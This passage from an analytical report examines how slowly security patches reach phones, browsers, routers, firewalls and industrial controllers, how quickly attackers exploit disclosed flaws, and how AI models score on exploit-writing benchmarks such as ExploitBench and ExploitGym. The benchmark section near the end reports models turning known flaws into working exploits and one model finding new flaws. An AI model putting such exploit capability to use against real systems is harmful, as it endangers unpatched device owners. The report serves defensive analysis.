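Every phone eventually reaches end of life, when its maker stops issuing patches. After that, the number of vulnerable phones falls only as people stop using them. The medians above are weak evidence about these phones, because Klischies and colleagues left out makers that had released no new model since the start of 2022, to keep defunct companies from skewing the results, and Shehada and Qian traced firmware for two recent models.

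On average, 93% of the known flaws in a new chipset model came from earlier generations through reused code. So when somebody finds a flaw in a current chip, many older phones probably have it too, including some that will never get the patch.

### iPhones

Apple controls both the iPhone's hardware and its operating system, iOS (Zinkus, Jois and Green, *Data Security on Mobile Devices*, 2021), so its fixes do not have to wait for a separate phone maker. Apple also occasionally publishes how many iPhones run each version of iOS. The iOS 26 figures below are Apple's, as given in 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

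| Date | Days since iOS 26 came out | iPhones from the last four years | All iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150 | 74% | 66% |
| 7 June 2026 | 265 | 86% | 79% |

iOS 27 came out in the week of 16 September 2026, according to Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you’ll use all the time*. Most iPhones were still on the previous version on 1 November, as Vaculík (2026), in *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27*, reported for a Czech technology site that tracks adoption. By 5 December the new version was on 60.7% of them, according to Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*. It therefore took somewhere between seven and twelve weeks to reach half.

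The iPhone figure is not directly comparable with Android's 71 days. The Android figure measures the time until a patch becomes available for a phone model, while the iPhone figure counts phones running the new version. A new version of iOS is also a large upgrade with new features, which some owners put off on purpose. Apple continues to send security fixes to people who stay on an older version, so an iPhone with a fully updated iOS 18 may be safer than one that has the first release of iOS 26 and nothing since.

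Some of the 21% of iPhones that were not on iOS 26 in June were therefore patched. iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026) splits the 21% into 14% on iOS 18 and 7% on something older. The iPhones that no longer get fixes are most likely within that 7%.

Estimates of how many phones have updated also depend heavily on the counting method. Apple counts devices that used its App Store on a given day, which leaves out unused phones. In January 2026, the analytics firm TelemetryDeck, which collects data from inside apps, put iOS 26 adoption at about 60%. StatCounter, which measures website visits, put it at roughly a quarter of that, as 9to5Mac reported. Apple's figure a month later was close to TelemetryDeck's, and heise online's *Apple provides initial figures for iOS 26* (2026) calls the StatCounter numbers faulty.

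Having a single supplier makes a clearer difference for security fixes. Klischies and colleagues cite older research in which Apple and Microsoft had an operating system fix ready on the day of publication for 76–78% of the flaws they disclosed. Android phone makers usually have no update ready when a chip flaw becomes public.

### Browsers

Google updates its Chrome browser much faster than its Pixel phones. Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). On 8 September 2026, Google began releasing a new version of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four.

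Chrome is built from public code, so a fix can be public before users receive it. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* lists shortening that gap as an aim of the new schedule. Companies that need more time can choose a version with an eight-week cycle, though Google recommends the faster one for most of their users.

A release schedule shows when a fix is available, but not how many copies of the browser have it. The large studies of how quickly patches reach users' computers are much older. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. For the median flaw, it took 45 days for half of the vulnerable computers to be patched, but this time varied widely between programs.

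| Program | Versions that updated automatically | Median days until half of computers had the patch | Patches that reached 90% of computers during the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 | 93% |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 | 39% |
| Word | 37% | 79 | 50% |
| Safari | 0% | 123 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 15% | 247 | 5% |

Even Chrome's patches took a median of 246 days to reach 90% of computers. Nappa and colleagues looked at installed browsers, including ones that hardly anyone opened. An earlier study by Dübendorfer and colleagues found that 97% of Chrome copies had a new version within 21 days, compared with 85% for Firefox, but it covered only browsers in active use because it relied on visits to Google's servers. The 21 days are a better guide to the risk for somebody who browses with Chrome every day.

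Half of the computers with the Flash plug-in for playing video and animation also had Adobe Air, which came with its own copy of Flash, and updating one copy did not update the other. Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could reach the unused copy even when the one in daily use was up to date. An owner or a study that checked only the main program would wrongly count the computer as repaired.

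Attackers also get advance notice when two programs share code, because the first program's patch reveals the flaw before users of the second have a patch to install. For 80 flaws that each affected two programs, the patches came out a median of 11 days apart and at most 118 days apart. The same could happen with the flaws that AI models have recently found in Firefox, where other programs contain the same code.

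### What makes updating fast

The evidence for automatic installation is the strongest. Nappa and colleagues cite a study of 300 million Windows users in which 90% had every previous patch, compared with fewer than 5% before Microsoft switched on automatic updates by default. About 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. In Nappa and colleagues' own data, versions with silent updates reached half of computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for versions that needed the user's help. This comparison is rough because several programs introduced silent updates only near the end of the study.

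Automation does not fully explain how quickly software gets patched. In the 2015 data, Firefox updated faster than Word, Reader and Flash, even though almost none of its versions updated silently. People may accept an update sooner when the prompt comes from a program they use every day. On the Pixel, automatic installation could not have helped with the flaws described in *Aftershock* until Google put the fixes into the firmware.

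Having one supplier removes the wait between companies, but it doesn't guarantee quick fixes. Google maintains the common kernel, publishes the bulletins and makes the Pixel, yet fixes for the phone still took about six months. Shehada and Qian did not measure other phone makers, which have at least as many steps to complete.

The size of each change probably explains part of the contrast between the Pixel and Chrome. Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle* quotes Google's argument that smaller releases cause less disruption and make faults easier to trace. Google has an interest in saying so and published no comparison alongside the announcement, but the reasoning is sound. If a two-week update breaks something, engineers have only two weeks of changes to search. When a phone stays on an old kernel branch, its eventual update grows larger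 and needs more testing, which gives the maker more reason to wait.

Phones and chips are also harder to test than browsers. A chip patch may have to work in hundreds of phone models, while browser makers have to test on only a handful of operating systems. Changes to radio software can require new approval from regulators.

Releasing updates quickly is less risky when they can be undone. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 did so much damage because the faulty update went out automatically and the computers it crashed could not simply download a correction. A maker can limit such damage by sending an update to a small share of users first and restoring the old version if something breaks. But undoing a security patch also brings back the flaw it fixed, so the maker has to produce a corrected patch quickly, while attackers may already be studying the first one.

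## Routers, firewalls and industrial controllers

Unlike a phone, a home router has no screen to show its owner that an update is ready, and many owners never open its settings page after the day they plug it in. Professionals usually maintain firewalls and industrial controllers, but restarting one to install a patch can disconnect an office or stop a production line. All of this equipment also tends to stay in use longer than a phone, often after its maker has stopped issuing patches.

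### Home routers and connected devices

A flaw that became public in October 2026 shows how a fix can fail to reach routers. The flaw lets anyone within Wi-Fi range take over a router without knowing the password. The faulty code comes from Broadcom, which sells router makers both chips and the software to run them. *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (Kaiser, 2026) dates the code to 2010 or earlier. Broadcom quietly released a patch in 2018 that Kaiser says was incomplete, and it advised router makers to switch to other software.

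When Kaiser reported the flaw in July 2026, Broadcom replied that it had known about it since 2018 and that he should contact the device makers (TechSpot, *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi*, 2026). It declined to request a CVE number because it considered the code obsolete. Router makers and internet providers use those numbers to identify the fixes they need, so the warning probably never reached them. Kaiser confirmed the flaw on routers from three of Belgium's four big internet providers and estimates that 1.5 million devices are vulnerable there. He expects that one family of chips will never get a fix. AI helped him find the flaw in less than a week, which he says would have taken months by hand.

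Besides Broadcom's code, router firmware (the software built into the device) contains dozens of open-source components, which router makers often don't update for years. *AUTOFIRM* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) extracted the components from thousands of firmware files and compared their version numbers with a database of known flaws. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (Oser, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) used release notes from only one manufacturer, the camera maker Axis. The security company NetRise checked for one well-known Wi-Fi flaw from 2014, as reported in Help Net Security's *Many networking devices are still vulnerable to pixie dust attack*.

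| Source | What it examined | How much the makers fixed | Time to a fix, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6,901 firmware files from 37 makers | 32.7% of cases; the vulnerable version stayed in the other 67.3% | 1.34 years on average |
| Oser and colleagues | 793 Axis models | 370 models received patches, 423 received none | 2.6 years on average, with a median of 1.7 |
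| Help Net Security | 24 Wi-Fi devices from six makers | 4 devices | About 9 years |

All the times in the last column exclude flaws that nobody fixed, so they understate the wait. Other weaknesses in the data make the problem look worse than it is. A version number doesn't show whether the maker backported a fix or whether the device uses the faulty part of the component. The longest interval in the Axis data, 16.5 years, probably began before the device was on sale. A new camera built with an old component can ship with a flaw that has been public for a decade.

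Thirteen of the 20 unpatched devices in NetRise's sample were still under support, so their makers could not say that the products were too old to fix. The sample is small, however, and half of it came from TP-Link.

When a shared component has a flaw, each manufacturer that uses it also has to fix its own products. In July 2026, runZero disclosed seven flaws in FatFs, a small piece of software that cameras, drones and industrial controllers use to read USB drives and memory cards. No patch was available at the time, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Flaws Disclosed in Filesystem Bundled Into Millions of Embedded Devices* (2026). An attacker has to get a malicious drive or file onto the device, which makes mass attacks harder. Even after someone fixes FatFs, each manufacturer will have to build, test and publish new firmware for every affected model.

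The owner then has to install the update. Newer routers often update themselves, but for many older ones somebody has to download a file and load it by hand. One team of researchers kept its full account of an earlier Broadcom flaw private for several years because it doubted that many owners would install the fix. About 15 million devices on the internet had the flawed software when the problem first came to light. The team published in 2017 and complained in its announcement, preserved in the *Penetration Testing mailing list archives*, that people rarely update their routers. Even that delay may have been too short, because routers and cameras often stay in service for six to ten years, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*.

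### Devices past end of life

Many of those routers stay in use after their makers stop supporting them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues searched the internet every week for ten months to find 894 discontinued models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear (*A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*, 2021). They found about 2.2 million active devices, nearly 300,000 of them more than five years past their end of life. The total may count some devices twice because home internet addresses often change.

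The researchers also collected 294 known flaws in discontinued D-Link models. Of these flaws, 182 were discovered only after the model's end of life, when its owners could no longer expect a patch. D-Link sometimes patched a serious flaw in an old product, but only for a few of the affected models, and some of the patches didn't work. By studying the patches, Wang and colleagues identified 13 more vulnerable models that no public database listed, and attackers could have done the same.

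In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) loaded 3,569 firmware versions for 566 router and camera models into an emulator, which imitates the hardware, and tried exploits for 54 public flaws. At least one exploit worked on 312 of the models. On 181 models, an exploit worked against the latest firmware, and the maker had never acknowledged that the model had the flaw. Owners of these devices had no patch to install and no warning. The researchers used ZoomEye, a search engine similar to Shodan, to estimate that 1.04 million such devices were active on the internet in spring 2025.

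The number of models is more reliable than the number of devices. When the researchers checked 60 of their results by hand, 13 were wrong. (They report an error rate of 18.3%, but 13 out of 60 is 21.7%.) In nine of the 13 cases, the exploit had triggered a different flaw than intended, so the device was still vulnerable.

ZoomEye is a bigger source of doubt. Wang and colleagues tested it on ten discontinued models and could confirm only between 24% and 70% of the results they sampled. For one of them, D-Link's DIR-632 router, ZoomEye listed 2,317 devices. About five years later, Tay and colleagues reported more than 150,000. A discontinued router can't have become 60 times as common, so either the earlier search missed nearly all of them or the later one includes many old or mistaken entries. But ZoomEye also misses most home devices, because they do not answer requests from the internet.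 The true number of unpatchable devices could be well below or well above a million.

Official lists of affected products leave out many of these devices. In one case from 2017, evidence from the vulnerability's finder, Netgear, and tests by Tay and colleagues together pointed to 15 affected Netgear models. Public notices mentioned ten, and Netgear patched one. It considered six of the others too old to support. An owner who checks the list may wrongly conclude that their router is safe, even though an attacker can try a published exploit on any Netgear router, listed or not.

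End-of-life policies explain much, but not all, of this. For 109 of the vulnerable models, the exploit became public while the maker still supported the product, yet the maker neither acknowledged nor patched the flaw. Router makers also reuse code, as chip makers do, and four exploits reported only for discontinued devices also worked on supported ones. A maker that discards reports about old products can therefore miss flaws in the products it still sells.

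Criminals use these old flaws. In June 2026, G DATA (2026), a German security company, described malware that had infected 4,300 ageing devices, mostly in South Korea and China. Two of the three flaws the malware used have CVE numbers from 2013 and 2016. Botnets are networks of hijacked devices that criminals use to flood websites with traffic or to hide where an attack comes from. VulnCheck's *Exploring Network Edge Devices* (2026) found that 65% of the network equipment flaws exploited by botnets affected products that had reached end of life or probably had.

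Delaying attackers' access to a cyber-capable model does not produce patches for discontinued routers. If defenders use the delay to find a new flaw in one, the maker is unlikely to fix it, and publishing the details mostly helps attackers. The router stays exposed until its owner or the internet provider replaces it.

### Firewalls and VPN gateways

Companies maintain their edge devices better than most people maintain their home routers. Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations fully repaired about 54% of the attacked flaws in edge devices over the year, with a median repair time of 32 days. That was somewhat better than the figures for all flaws in the KEV catalogue, which were 38% and 38 days. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* nevertheless called the edge-device figures startling.

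Verizon's all-or-nothing count may explain some of that difference, because a company with two firewalls and 2,000 laptops will find it easier to finish patching the firewalls. Urgency probably matters too, since Cyentia's 369-day half-life for network equipment covers flaws of every kind, including minor ones in internal switches. An administrator who fixes a firewall under attack within a month may leave a routine flaw in a switch for a year.

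Attackers target firewalls and VPN gateways despite the faster patching because these devices have to face the internet, so attackers can reach them without tricking an employee. An attacker who controls one may be able to read passwords and traffic passing through it and move on to the rest of the network. Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, says an intruder on such a device can also survive a clean-up of the victim's computers. Intruders are harder to notice there because the security software that companies install on laptops usually can't run on a firewall. Edge devices were the target in 22% of the break-ins Verizon studied for its 2025 report that exploited a software flaw, up from 3% a year earlier.

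An intruder who gets into a device before it is patched may remain afterward. Studies of patching count such a device as repaired, although its owner still has to find and remove whatever the attacker left behind. In June 2026, attackers were installing backdoors on Ivanti Sentry gateways less than 48 hours after the patch came out, according to press reports collected on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page. In September, attackers targeted MikroTik routers before a patch existed, and Shadowserver lists a report that more than 122,500 of these routers had the relevant login service open to the internet.

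Owners who are slow to patch their routers remain targets for years. In April 2023, British and American authorities warned that the state-backed hacking group APT28 was breaking into poorly maintained Cisco routers. One of the flaws it used dated from 2017, according to Shadowserver's *UK/US Joint Announcements Remind Us That Un-Remediated Vulnerabilities Snowball* (2023).

The figures from Verizon and Qualys also leave out most of the flaws that attackers exploit in network equipment. Only 23.7% of the edge-device flaws in VulnCheck's own catalogue of exploited flaws were also in CISA's list. VulnCheck defines edge devices broadly, and consumer routers and similar products account for 56% of its total. Many of the missing flaws are therefore in equipment that large companies seldom own, and they matter more for homes and small offices, which no company survey covers.

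### How fast do industrial controllers get patched?

An industrial controller is a small, sturdy computer that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves or conveyor belts. The industry calls these systems operational technology, to distinguish them from office computers. They have a reputation for going unpatched for years.

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Brandon Wang and colleagues, 2017) supports that reputation. It tracked more than 100,000 internet-connected industrial devices for three years and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Company computers may not do much better with ordinary flaws, since a half-life of 159 days would mean about 23% of them were fixed after 60 days if owners worked through them at a constant rate.

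The result covers only devices that a scan can reach, and the rest of industry could update faster or slower. Well-run power stations and chemical plants keep their controllers behind firewalls, out of reach of outside scans. Owners who put a controller on the internet often do so to manage it remotely, and they can sometimes update it remotely too. Many of these controllers are in small installations. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found that solar panel controllers were among the most common devices using Modbus, the most widespread industrial protocol.

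A scan's results also depend on what each device reports about itself. Only about a fifth of the Modbus devices that Rodda and Mavroudis found gave any identifying information, and almost none of those gave a firmware version. Nearly all devices using another protocol, EtherNet/IP, named their model, and many also gave the version. Patching rates measured from outside therefore describe only the models that report their version. If an owner replaces an old controller with a new one at the same address, the replacement can look like a firmware upgrade.

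Among the controllers whose firmware version Rodda and Mavroudis could read, the results varied by manufacturer. About 1,200 MicroLogix 1400 controllers, made by Rockwell Automation, still had a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code on them remotely, more than seven years after it became public in January 2018. Rockwell also still offered customers a firmware version with a different flaw, patched in 2021, and the researchers found no warning about it. Siemens controllers did better, but about half were unpatched. Each count was taken at one point in time, so it shows how many devices were still vulnerable but not how quickly the others were patched or taken offline.

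### How many controllers are on the internet?

Rodda and Mavroudis counted 68,243 exposed devices worldwide. Bitsight found about 170,000 a month for most of 2025 (Umbelino, 2026, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*). The difference does not mean that exposure more than doubled.

Bitsight counts every internet address at which an industrial protocol answered during the month. Many industrial devices change address often, so one controller can appear several times. Bitsight also includes the Niagara Fox protocol, used to manage large buildings, which Rodda and Mavroudis left out. Niagara Fox and Modbus together make up about half of Bitsight's count. Rodda and Mavroudis relied on Shodan, which picks up a device only if its reply contains certain identifying words. Both counts probably include some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

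Bitsight's own figures show the trend more reliably because Umbelino compares the same 13 protocols from year to year. By that measure, exposure peaked in January 2025, below the 200,000 that Bitsight had expected, and then held roughly steady. Newer controllers also have built-in web servers and other ordinary internet services, which give attackers more ways in. Exposure through these services was slowly rising.

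### Why plants wait

In a TXOne Networks survey of 150 executives, 85% said their organisation does not patch its industrial systems regularly, and most install patches quarterly or less often. TXOne benefits from that finding because it sells protection for systems that are hard to patch, but the respondents' reasons are plausible. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reports that 48% cited a lack of staff or expertise, 47% feared disruption, and 43% lacked patch testing or other support from the supplier.

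Nearly 60% apply patches during planned maintenance, when the equipment is off anyway. An unplanned stop can be very expensive, and some processes take days to restart safely. The maintenance schedule therefore largely determines the delay. If a plant patches every 90 days and a flaw becomes public on a random day, there is a two-in-three chance that the next patching day falls within 60 days. For a plant that stops once a year, the chance is 16%. If a quarter of the devices were on a quarterly schedule and the rest on a yearly one, about 29% would have the patch within 60 days, which would fit the result from the scans.

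Safety rules can delay patching further. An engineer or outside assessor may have approved a control system with one combination of hardware and software. A patch changes that combination, so the plant may have to prove again that an emergency stop works before it can restart production. Suppliers often insist on approving patches too, including those for the Windows computers that operators use to supervise the controllers. In the TXOne survey, 41% of organisations delay patching until the supplier supports the patch. A plant that patches without the supplier's approval could lose its warranty or its right to support if something breaks.

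A controller can also run for 20 to 30 years. Few owners will replace a working controller just because its software is old, and the maker may have dropped support long before the controller wears out.

### Protecting a controller without a patch

When a plant can't install a patch, it can sometimes block the attack in other ways, such as switching off the vulnerable feature or allowing only certain computers to connect. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) examined how often suppliers explain how to do this. Eight analysts reviewed all 1,391 flaws in the KEV catalogue on 1 August 2025.

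| What the supplier offered besides a patch | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| No advisory at all | 11.3% |
| An advisory with no workaround | 70.4% |
| Only general advice | 5.0% |
| Specific steps that a plant could follow | 13.4% |

Only two of the catalogued flaws were in software made specifically for industrial control. But industrial sites also use Windows computers, browsers and firewalls, and the researchers estimate that 65.4% of the catalogued flaws could occur at these sites. The estimate relies on an OpenAI model's sorting of products into categories, so it shows where the software might be in use but not how many plants have it.

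Huff and colleagues then tried to fill the gap by matching published descriptions of how attackers exploit each flaw with known ways to block those techniques. They produced 252 workarounds for 198 flaws. The most common was to divide the network into separate zones, so that an attacker who gets into an office computer cannot reach the controllers. The researchers rated many of these measures as highly effective but have not yet tested them on real equipment. Dividing a network also takes planning, and a badly chosen rule can block a command that the plant needs. Even so, one well-made barrier can cover many flaws, including undiscovered ones, without changing the controller's software.

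### Open without any flaw

Many controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them. The Modbus protocol has no passwords or encryption, so a device that uses it cannot distinguish an operator's command from an attacker's. In 2024, malware called FrostyGoop used ordinary Modbus commands to shut off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings. Bitsight found thousands of fuel-tank monitoring systems on the internet, most of which did not require a login. In May 2026, news reports said that US officials suspected Iran-linked hackers of breaking into such systems at petrol stations.

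Most industrial protocols have secure versions, but few plants use them. Some of these versions need new hardware, and others need digital certificates that somebody has to issue and renew for decades. Siemens added encryption and authentication to its newer controllers through a firmware update in 2014, but the update does not work on the older S7-300 series, which is still in service.

An attacker who only wants to send commands to a Modbus controller can therefore do so about as easily whether or not the controller is fully patched. This attacker doesn't need a model that finds flaws, so restricting such models would not protect the controller. Rodda and Mavroudis recommend taking controllers off the public internet or, where the owner needs remote access, putting them behind an encrypted connection. Owners can do this without waiting for the supplier to write a patch.

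## How fast attackers turn a disclosed flaw into an attack

Attackers who need a flaw have to build an exploit and use it before the owner installs the patch. Security companies measure attackers' speed as time to exploit, the number of days from a starting date to the first known attack. The starting date is usually the day the flaw was disclosed or its patch was released. The number is negative if attackers used the flaw before that date.

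The time to exploit can be positive or negative depending on the starting date. Suppose attackers first used Copy Fail, the 2026 Linux flaw, on 1 May, the day CISA added it to the KEV catalogue. The time to exploit is then 30 days counted from the upstream patch, 2 days from the public announcement, and minus 18 days from Ubuntu's notice of a fixed kernel on 19 May.

### Why the average is negative

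Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known figures, which measure the time from a patch's release to exploitation. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For flaws disclosed in 2023 it was 5 days, according to the same site's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. In Mandiant's annual review, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the 2025 estimate to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

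That describes zero-days, but the mean also includes n-days. The 2023 figure comes from 138 flaws that attackers used. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum (matthewnichols, 2024), counts 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days.

Flaws exploited before a patch (zero-days) and flaws exploited after one need separate time-to-exploit figures, because a combined mean shifts with the share of each. Suppose attackers exploited seven of ten flaws 19 days before the patch and the other three 21 days after it. The mean is minus 7 days, although no flaw was exploited near that time. If the split were five and five, the mean would be plus 1 day, even though no attacker had become faster or slower. A median would not help, because with seven zero-days out of ten it is minus 19 days, which reflects only the zero-days.

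In the 2023 study of 41 n-days, attackers were most likely to start using a flaw within a month of its patch, and they had started on nearly all of them within six months. Companies repair flaws under attack on a similar timescale, and in 2025 they took about two and a half weeks to fix half of them. A company that patches in a few days will therefore often be ahead of the first attack on an n-day, while one that takes three months usually won't.

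The number of zero-days only partly explains the falling mean. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), also at Google, counted 100 zero-days under attack in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The rise in 2025 may have helped lower the mean from minus 1 day to minus 7, but the mean also fell in 2024, when the count dropped. Attackers may also have started exploiting zero-days or n-days earlier, or Mandiant may have recorded fewer n-days, and the mean alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

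Late attacks are also missing from the figures for recent years. Mandiant's 2023 study came out in October 2024, so it could count a flaw disclosed in December 2023 only if attackers used it within about ten months. Including flaws that attackers first used in 2025 would have raised the mean. Attackers had even less time to use flaws disclosed in late 2025 before Mandiant published its figure of minus 7.

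### How often nobody knows the date

All of these figures need a date for the first attack, and that date is usually missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, tested how far public records can supply it in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. Their software collects dated evidence from CVE records, suppliers' advisories, several catalogues of exploited flaws and reported sightings of attacks. For each flaw, it picks the earliest evidence of each event and links to the source. When the records date two events only to the same day, it leaves their order open.

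On 3 November 2026 the collection held 3,758 flaws with some evidence of exploitation.

| Event | Share of the 3,758 flaws with a date |
|---|---|
| Some evidence of exploitation | 99.9% |
| Disclosure | 98.1% |
| Publication of exploit code | 36.4% |
| Patch | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 9.6% |
| Private report to the maker | 0% |

The data in the first row are less reliable than they appear. For about two-thirds of the flaws, the exploitation date is the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Only 875 dates (23%) come from first-hand observation, almost all of it by Shadowserver's honeypots, which record only attacks on themselves. Another 343 come from Telegram posts sorted by a language model whose error rate nobody has measured.

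Catalogues also add old flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened. In all, 1,041 of the exploitation dates fall on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, so they are not useful for estimating when attacks began.

With those bulk dates removed, exploitation evidence followed disclosure for 2,389 flaws, by a median of 298 days, and preceded it for only 69. That median is about ten months longer than Mandiant's average "time to exploit" of minus 7 days. Late catalogue listings push the median up, as do honeypots that began collecting data years after a flaw became public. Mandiant looks at one year's flaws at a time, and the ones it tracks are disproportionately zero-days. I would not use either figure as the time an ordinary owner has to install a patch.

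The researchers had exploitation and patch dates in a clear order for far fewer flaws, only 366. The patch came first for 307 of these. For the other 59, it came a median of 7.6 days after the recorded exploitation. That delay is mostly the time from a catalogue listing to a fixed package from Red Hat, so the real gap between first attack and first fix could be longer or shorter.

A single error in the source data can change such figures a lot. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first run, one data feed had labelled the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting this cut the number of flaws that appeared to have been exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. They found the error because they could trace each date to its record, which outsiders can't do with an aggregate such as Mandiant's mean.

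### What changes at disclosure

Published exploit code is easier to date than an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues of 75,807 flaws, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time to publication was 2 days, but a minority of exploits took so long that the mean was 91 days. A system owner who expected to have 91 days would therefore be too late for most of the exploits.

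Disclosure seems to bring many more attackers, although publishing an exploit is not itself an attack. In a 2012 study that the same paper cites, Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 zero-days, or flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and afterwards their volume rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That figure is the extreme case in a small, old sample, but it suggests that a zero-day may threaten only a few selected targets until it becomes public, and everyone else afterwards.

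At least two groups used ToolShell, an attack on Microsoft's SharePoint servers, before the patches came out in late July 2025. Mandiant saw three more start using it afterwards, one of them to deploy ransomware. Installing the patches promptly could have kept out those three groups, but not the earlier ones.

The danger from a disclosed flaw fades slowly. Attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after disclosure, according to the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

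### Do owners ever get there first?

Qualys compared how quickly attackers exploited flaws with how quickly owners repaired them, using the 52 catalogued flaws with a confirmed date of first attack. For 88% of them, the first attack came before the average repair. Qualys concludes that faster manual patching is no longer enough to stay ahead of attackers.

The 52 flaws are not a random sample, and Qualys accepts that its selection method may favour prominent ones. Attackers had used 26 of them before disclosure and another three on the day itself, so no owner could have patched those 29 in time. If 88% means 46 flaws, owners patched 17 of the remaining 23 too late and six in time.

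Even 17 out of 23 is a poor record, and owners could have avoided some of the losses. Attackers first used a flaw in WebLogic, the business server software, 71 days after disclosure, when the average repair took 242 days. But this comparison overstates how badly owners did. A few very slow machines can raise the average repair time, and the attack date is for the first attack anywhere in the world, so most organisations that patched on day 80 would have escaped.

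### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers are known to have used fewer than 1% of published flaws. By Qualys' strict count, they used 0.74% of the flaws published in 2025, up from 0.52% in 2022. Over all years, 1,517 of 315,354 published flaws, or 0.48%, were in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in February 2026. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected a wider range of evidence and found about 0.9%. These are minimum figures, because some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't happened yet.

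Whether attackers would exploit a larger share of disclosed flaws if AI made it cheaper depends on why they leave the rest alone. Among flaws disclosed in 2023 with at least one public exploit, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72%. The affected software may be rare, the published code may not work reliably, or an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw at all.

Two cases in the same Mandiant study suggest that attacks also take longer to appear when a flaw is harder to exploit. Attackers quickly used an easy flaw in a payments plug-in for WordPress websites. A flaw in Fortinet's firewall software got immediate publicity and public exploits, but attacks took much longer to appear, which Mandiant attributes partly to built-in defences that were hard to get past. A capable model could shorten that kind of delay, but it would do little to make an obscure program worth attacking.

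The largest effect is therefore likely to be on hard-to-exploit flaws in widely used products. If the overall share of flaws that attackers exploit doubled from 0.74% to about 1.5%, they would still ignore more than 98% of flaws, but system owners would have twice as many urgent patches to install.

### What models can do with a known flaw

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, but an attacker still has to use that knowledge to take control of a machine. Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure how well AI models do this.

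*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The models were given the patch and a short description for each flaw, and V8's normal protections stayed on. Automatic checks recorded how far each model got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own. The eight public models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 ran code of its own, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18.

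*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received a description and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data within two hours, and a second model checked that it had used the intended flaw. The main results are for systems with standard defences switched off. Turning those defences on reduced success substantially, though not to zero.

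By September, scores on both had risen sharply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Results published | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 1 of 41 flaws | 13.4% |
| Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 18 of 41 flaws | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 30.4% |
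| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 42.4% |

The May and September rows are only roughly comparable. For example, OpenAI removed the ExploitGym time limit for its own two models, though it says this made little difference.

Old flaws are also an easier test if a model has read about them in training. OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra's score fell from 100% on the older flaws to 39.0% on these. The drop may be partly because Astra remembered the older flaws from training. The new test was also harder in other ways, since it included official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. The 39% score is more worrying for defenders than the 100%, because these flaws were at most about three months old and many machines are still unpatched at that age. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. During the test, Astra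 also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

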